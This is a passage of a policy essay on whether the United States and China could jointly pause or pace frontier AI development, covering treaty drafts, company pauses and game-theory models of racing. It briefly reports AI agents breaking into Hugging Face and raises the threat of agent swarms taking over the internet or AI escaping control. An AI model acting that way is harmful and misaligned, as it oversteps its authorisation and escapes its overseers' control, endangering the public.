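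| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing, but progress slows | Limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | Left open | Left open |

### The 2023 letter and its aftermath

FLI's letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

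No leading lab adopted the pause, and no government imposed one. In April, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not commit to the letter's terms. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. The letter left "more powerful" undefined, so a lab could have disputed whether its next model counted.

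Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or hack to any significant degree, and so gave researchers little to study. He compared the idea to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of using a pause to research dangerous behaviour, but it is weaker against what the letter proposed, since companies could have agreed on auditing rules without a dangerous model to audit.

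Later papers proposed ways to carry out a pause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of chip supply controls, licensing and hardware changes that would prevent training above a critical size. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a treaty, which it says China would have to sign too (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*).

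### From a statement to a treaty draft

The Statement on Superintelligence, FLI's second major appeal, is much shorter than the first. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories a bipartisan coalition. The statement does not propose a compute limit or say which states should enforce the ban, which probably made it easier for people with different politics to sign.

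Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the Chinese founders of the IDAIS meetings, were among the signatories. Zhang is also a former president of the technology company Baidu. Their signatures show that the idea of a ban has serious support among Chinese scientists, but neither man speaks for the Chinese government or runs a company that would have to stop work under a ban.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill would be stricter than the Statement, under which scientists and the public could eventually allow development to resume.

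The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed plan. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would cap further training of existing models at 10²³. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 21 times the main limit, and training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times. The treaty would therefore keep new training below the scale of 2023, although people could keep using existing models. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low.

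They would also ban clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could still train a modest model in secret, but would need either a long time or many such clusters to exceed the main limit.

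The most controversial article would restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could match one 27 times larger today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues expect the research ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people and would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

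The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. The restrictions could end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Other conditions might include controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the technology cautiously. The authors acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and forgo useful technology, and that the political will for it does not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The two governments have begun with a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither has presented these as steps towards a halt.

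### What the companies and their employees asked for

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It did not call for an immediate pause, but expected to slow or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised research on verification. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported that Anthropic had "advocate[d] for a pause", on condition that labs in several countries stopped together. The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing the week before, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt its motives.

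Anthropic acknowledged that companies can hide training runs more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that whoever cheats on a pause might take the lead. It added that one lab could stop immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

The employees' July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison. Many headlines suggested that the letter asked for more, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not call for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI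 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated the letter as part of the momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", which makes it easy to miss the difference between pausing and pacing.

IFP, an American think tank, has since connected the request to official diplomacy by recommending that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would give the dialogue technical work without committing either government to slow down.

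### Amodei's plan, and its place for China

Amodei changed his mind during 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed slowing down so that safety work could catch up, adding that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

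His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since competition law might otherwise forbid such a deal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he imagined four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level would be a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

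The steps among democracies would be limited, because Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures are meant to preserve the lead that gives American companies time to be careful, but they also give China less reason to cooperate. The New Indian Express criticised Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not stop alone but argued that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances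 also matter.

Amodei took a harder line that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound every relevant party. The question matters because the first reason loses most of its force if China stops too. Someone could still oppose a joint pause for the other two reasons, but would have to show that they are sufficient without the first.

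The November essay is more specific about pacing inside the United States. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. The wait, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give researchers time to study each model first.

### The argument for stopping together

The argument for a joint pause depends on four premises: the danger from AI is serious, extra time would reduce it, neither country can gain enough time by acting alone, and an agreement could bind both.

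Scher and colleagues base their case for the danger partly on expert opinion. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. No government would license a power station that carried such a risk. But these numbers are guesses, and nobody has a tested method for deriving them. The incidents so far have done little damage, and several look like failures of ordinary security. OpenAI could have prevented the worst of the Hugging Face attack by acting on its own alarms, so a sceptic can reasonably ask for better security before a pause.

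Amodei replies that the agents at Hugging Face lacked the ability to do great harm, and that a similar but more capable swarm might do more. Waiting for firmer evidence also makes control harder if someone trains a dangerous system in the meantime. Scher and colleagues point out that governments must then control how people use that system as well as how companies train the next one. This is a good case for precaution, but it does not settle how much to take. A person who puts the risk at 1 percent might gladly accept a 90-day wait and still reject a treaty lasting decades.

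The premise about time is harder to assess. One objection is that researchers learn how to make AI safe largely by building and using better AI. In an experiment Anthropic described, two researchers spent about a week studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible result. Agents built on Claude closed 97 percent, using about 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of compute. If stronger models can do safety research this well, stopping their development might delay progress on safety as well as the danger.

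But the pause proposals leave existing models running, so researchers could keep using them for this work. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The experiment also relied on humans to choose the problem and the scoring, and its result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AI researchers will be trustworthy or capable enough to solve alignment, and they think even five years might be too short.

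Progress could also jump when a pause ends, using up some of the time gained. If research continued during an 18-month ban on large training runs, companies could get about five times as much from the same compute by the end, at the rate of improvement the MIRI draft assumes. They would also have more chips. Restricting research and chips would reduce the jump but make the pause far more burdensome. Delay would also mean more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors could cure his disease, gives this as a reason for urgency.

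A pause seems most useful if researchers have current models to study, a list of problems to solve and an agreed test of success. The evidence supports a pause of a year or two under those conditions better than an open-ended halt, because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, companies elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two governments brought other countries in. A pause that bound both governments would require each to verify that the other had stopped, which existing AI agreements do not provide for.

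### The companies' own pauses in 2026

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August and September after incidents involving its agents.

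These decisions show that a leading developer can stop a major activity and stay in business. Anthropic announced its delay in the month it listed on the stock market, when investors might have been expected to react badly. A company can also use a few extra weeks productively.

But the rest of the industry did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI had released two new models by late November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the lead over Chinese developers, who trail by six to seven months. A company can pause for that long once or twice and stay ahead of them, but a pause of a year or more would eliminate the lead unless Chinese companies stopped too.

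Anthropic and OpenAI also chose for themselves what to stop, for how long and on what conditions to resume, and either could change its mind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Outside evaluators could make a company's promises more credible. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz writes that the labs have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies would presumably be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country.

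Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Washington can therefore hold back a finished American model at short notice. A joint pause would also require it to stop training inside American companies, and Beijing to do the same with Chinese developers.

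## Why each side fears stopping first

A government might want AI development to stop everywhere and still refuse to stop its own companies, because it cannot be sure that its rival will stop too. Vice President JD Vance raised this worry in 2025 when he asked whether China would pause if the United States did. How much the worry matters depends on what a country would gain by racing while its rival paused and what it would lose by pausing alone, and researchers disagree about both.

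### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other, and each ends up with more than it would have wanted if the other had held back. This can happen even when neither plans to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that states often make others less safe by trying to make themselves safer. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a threat.

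AI fits this pattern in some ways. A model that finds software flaws helps both people repairing them and people exploiting them, so a rival cannot tell from the model alone what its owner intends. US officials defend chip export controls as protective, while China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge its own strength.

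The comparison is weaker in other ways. Private companies build most AI systems for profit. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals, so falling behind is less permanent. Most importantly, an AI system that escapes control could harm its developer as much as anyone else, whereas an extra missile rarely endangers the country that owns it.

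People who expect a race can overlook the option of avoiding one. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the case in which neither country built.

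### When racing always pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does best by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did than if both did. The table applies this game to a pause, using invented scores. Each cell lists the American score first and the Chinese score second.

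| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China stops, the United States gets 3 by stopping too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore race and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both stopped. Exchanging promises would not help, since each would still gain by breaking its own.

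The outlook for an agreement improves if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each stops for as long as the other does, but threatens to race for good after a single breach. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A government that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Both choices are worth 6 when *w* is one half, and keeping the agreement is worth more when *w* is higher.

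A low *w* can come from impatience or from doubt that there will be a next round. A president with a year left in office may not care much about a race that resumes under a successor. If one year of secret training could bring permanent dominance, the threat to start racing afterwards would be empty, because the loser could no longer catch up.

Detection can deter cheating even within a single round. Suppose the other side has a chance *p* of catching a cheater early enough to resume racing, which leaves the cheater with 1 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, on average, compared with 3 for honesty. It no longer has an advantage once *p* reaches one half.

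That sounds achievable, but the required rate depends on how much undetected cheating is worth. If it were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would need to catch about 89 percent of cheats. They would also have to catch them before the forbidden training produced anything useful.

### When stopping pays only if the other side stops

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a country would rather race alone than see both countries stop. A government that feared losing control of its own AI might prefer that both stop. Its position would then resemble the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others go hungry.

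| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides now do best if both stop, so neither would want to race if it were certain that the other had stopped. But a government that expects its rival to race should still race. If *p* is the chance that the other side stops, stopping is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If the United States were 70 percent confident that China would stop, it would get 2.8 on average by stopping and 2.7 by racing. At 60 percent, it would get 2.4 by stopping and 2.6 by racing, so it would race even though it would still prefer that both sides stop.

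Jervis argues that a hunter might doubt companions who all want the stag because they may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit appears, or may distrust someone else in the group. States also have the problem that leaders cannot bind their successors, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on AI.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections must remove the advantage of cheating. In a stag hunt, each side already wants to cooperate if the other does, so inspections only have to reassure it that the other is cooperating. Jervis also suggests splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check whether the other took the last step and loses little if it did not. Amodei's proposed 90-day wait between models is about the right size for such a step, because the United States would lose only about half its lead if China ignored it.

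### How knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

In both games, a country either stops or races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead let each competitor decide how many safety precautions to give up for speed. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
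2. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
3. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
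5. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, full enmity (1), and complete knowledge of each other, the leader's safety level will be the gap between their capabilities divided by the enmity, or 0.3. The second team could then overtake only by dropping its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, the leader's safety level would be 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

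Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams and a μ of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% |

Teams that know nothing about their strength all choose the same fairly high level of safety. Once they know their own capability, weak teams take more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, although at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the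 chance of disaster from 25 to 70 percent.

The model differs from the real competition in important ways. Its teams race only once, cannot make agreements, and cannot learn from a small accident before causing a large one. The US and China also can no longer be totally ignorant of each other's progress, since research groups compare American and Chinese AI systems within weeks of their release.

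In talks between the governments, it is useful to distinguish information about how capable a rival is from information about whether it is keeping a promise. The model covers only information about capability, and more of it could be harmful if it showed that the race was close. In the stag hunt, a government needs to know whether its rival is keeping a promise. Officials could therefore exchange methods for testing dangerous models without comparing the scores of unreleased ones, and inspectors could report whether a company had kept to a limit without revealing how good its models were.

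Armstrong and colleagues note that too much secrecy can interfere with building trust. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, since it lowers the danger in every row of the table. A believable promise to share new medicines, and not to use the technology for coercion, would make losing the race less frightening.

### Whether the winner would dominate

Some influential people think losing would be fatal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. Amodei wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A superintelligent system might, for instance, find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The rival could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

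If this is right, a country that stopped alone would lose everything and have no later chance to punish the other for cheating. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

Others doubt that any lead would be so decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who expect spying to make any advantage short-lived. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. If these skeptics are right, a pause would be less risky, because a country that stopped alone could recover. Stopping a rival would also be less urgent.

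In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the claim about dominance and argue that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if Chinese leaders did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or thought China could win the race. If they did not understand, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. If they thought China could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

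Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if the United States won. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and developing it fast enough to gain such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the system could be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They conclude that the two countries face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

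Their example gives each side 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a country should stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is above one in nine. In the earlier table, the threshold was two in three. It is lower here only because the example assumes a larger benefit from joint restraint, and the two camps disagree about how large that benefit is.

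Katzke and Futerman also show how a reasonable government could end up racing. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build. But if a credible agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the same leaders should prefer to stop.

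Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when each game applies. They assume that a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to maximise safety has none. They then ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a government would rather stop. For two equally capable countries in a race where the winner takes everything, and where a small lead makes a large difference, their formulas give these results:

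| How bad a catastrophe is, if a safe win is worth 1 | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 | Both race, whatever the other does |
| From 1.6 to about 8.9 | Each stops if it expects the other to stop |
| More than about 8.9 | Each stops, even if the other races |

A leader who fears human extinction would probably choose a number in the bottom row, while one who expects an expensive accident would choose one in the top row, even if both use the same facts about China. If a small lead matters only half as much to the result, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be confident of winning by racing.

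Roussel and colleagues find that a country that is far ahead may choose to stop while the other keeps racing to catch up. A large American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less so.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a joint halt more likely. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked that order more than a year before they published, so at least one government had moved the other way. The 15 percent figure is also a rough reading of expert surveys, and a lower figure would make racing more attractive.

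### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Two countries that do not trust each other might still hold back on AI development if each could wreck the other's work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

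Under MAIM, a government that saw its rival nearing a dangerous advantage could disrupt the project, for example with a cyberattack on the data centre. If that failed, it could threaten to bomb the building. Each government would expect this and so would not bid for dominance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat removes the payoff of 5 that a country hopes to gain by racing alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

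In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard deterrence as a promising strategy but doubt it could do more than slow AI down. Deterrence also carries a risk of military escalation. If companies protected their data centres well enough against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

The threat of missile strikes is also hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training a model. But they don't rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

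MAIM would require each government to watch the other's progress closely, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's progress raises the danger. MAIM would also make accidents harder to explain. If a power failure stopped an important training run in Shanghai, Chinese officials who expected American sabotage might blame the failure on it. An incident channel would be useful, but Washington would have trouble convincing Beijing that it was not responsible while openly reserving the right to sabotage Chinese projects.

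### Whether China is in the race

All these arguments assume that both countries are trying to reach superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race is partly a story told in the West. His 2018 paper with Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual one. He has since called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article by one of his co-authors.

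The case rests largely on what China's government has planned and funded. AI+, its most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose development paths China will "explore". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests it sees AI as a technology to use throughout the economy rather than a weapon to obtain first. The state also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one large project.

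Transformer also describes who in the United States benefits from the story. Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Their interest in the claim is a good reason to ask for evidence from China, though it does not make the claim false.

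That evidence is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but export controls limit what they can buy, so low spending does not prove low ambition. A secret state project also would not appear in a published plan. Still, the evidence suggests that Beijing has not made superintelligence a national goal in the way that some American officials assume. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

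If they are right, China might give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, but a low ceiling on training compute could still hurt the industries it wants to modernise with AI. American companies would also be racing mainly against each other, so Washington could slow them all down with less risk than the idea of a race with China implies. But Chinese companies would still catch up, whether or not their government cared about superintelligence.

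The story that the two countries are racing could also become true, because in the stag hunt, a government that wants joint restraint will still race once it thinks its rival probably will. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

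## What each government says about slowing down, and why it distrusts the other

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to slow its own AI companies. Trump usually says that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Chinese officials talk more readily about the dangers of AI, but they treat American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

### Washington wants to stay ahead

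When Trump launched his AI plan in July 2025, he said America had started the AI race and would win it. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Later that month, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

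He also cited the American lead as a reason to share little with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more, but most evaluators estimate closer to half a year, so he may have less time than he thinks.

By November Trump sounded more cautious. Explaining why he and Xi wanted "joint guardrails", he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also had domestic reasons to change his tone. Technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. But in the same appearance he promised to keep pushing for data centres and to penalise companies that build them abroad,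 so the guardrails and "moderate regulations" he has mentioned are unlikely to limit how fast companies train larger models.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) on ChinaTechNews. Ten days later he told CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. On this view, the two governments can exchange testing methods and warnings, but slowing down would weaken America's defences.

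Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that the top priority should be to rein in the leading labs, "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Sanders and Casar have their bill for a permanent ban. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss a slower pace in the September talks, but neither government mentioned a slower pace in its published results from the talks.

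The critics of Trump's policy who have made the most progress want tougher controls on China. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through cloud services. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales, tracking chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A president who negotiated a pause would have to defend it to these legislators as well as to the companies.

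### Beijing wants rules, but not a slowdown

On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei had asked in the same text for both a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, so Guo's answer doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a proposed slowdown without the limits. But no Chinese leader has proposed one.

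The day before Guo spoke, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published his own warning about AI in a state magazine. He listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen worried about fake videos, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, and wanted more Communist Party control over AI, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). He also wanted China to compete militarily with countries such as the United States. His warning therefore supports tighter supervision of AI inside China, but not slower development.

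In November the party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an article that came closer to the fears of American researchers. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

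China's main international proposal, the action plan it issued in July 2025, would speed up much of the AI industry. In translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a potential "international public good". The plan also calls for faster construction of power supplies, computing capacity and data centres, and for help to poorer countries that want their own AI, according to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A government could sign the plan and still limit the largest training runs, but a low cap on compute would conflict with the goal of expanding computing capacity.

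At the same conference in 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI body. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members and soon grew to 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories want AI supply chains that depend less on China. At the 2026 conference, Xi said that no single nation should dominate AI and objected to "overstretching" national security, Fortune (2026) reported. The new body could help Beijing bring other countries into an agreement with Washington, but its purpose so far is to spread access to AI.

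China regulates how companies offer AI to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services and carry out a security assessment before launching them. Other rules require labels on AI-generated material and forbid making an avatar of someone without their consent. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Gulf News in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that Beijing considers AI manageable through regulation. The rules have given officials practice in holding back products, but they don't seem to limit how much compute companies may use to train models.

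Researchers close to the state have gone further than the government. In May 2026, CICIR, a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published an essay naming AI as an area where China and the United States need "constructive strategic stability", according to AI Safety in China. Liu Chong, who directs CICIR's institute for international security, has written about the need for shared terms for AI risks and about when developers should slow or halt training.

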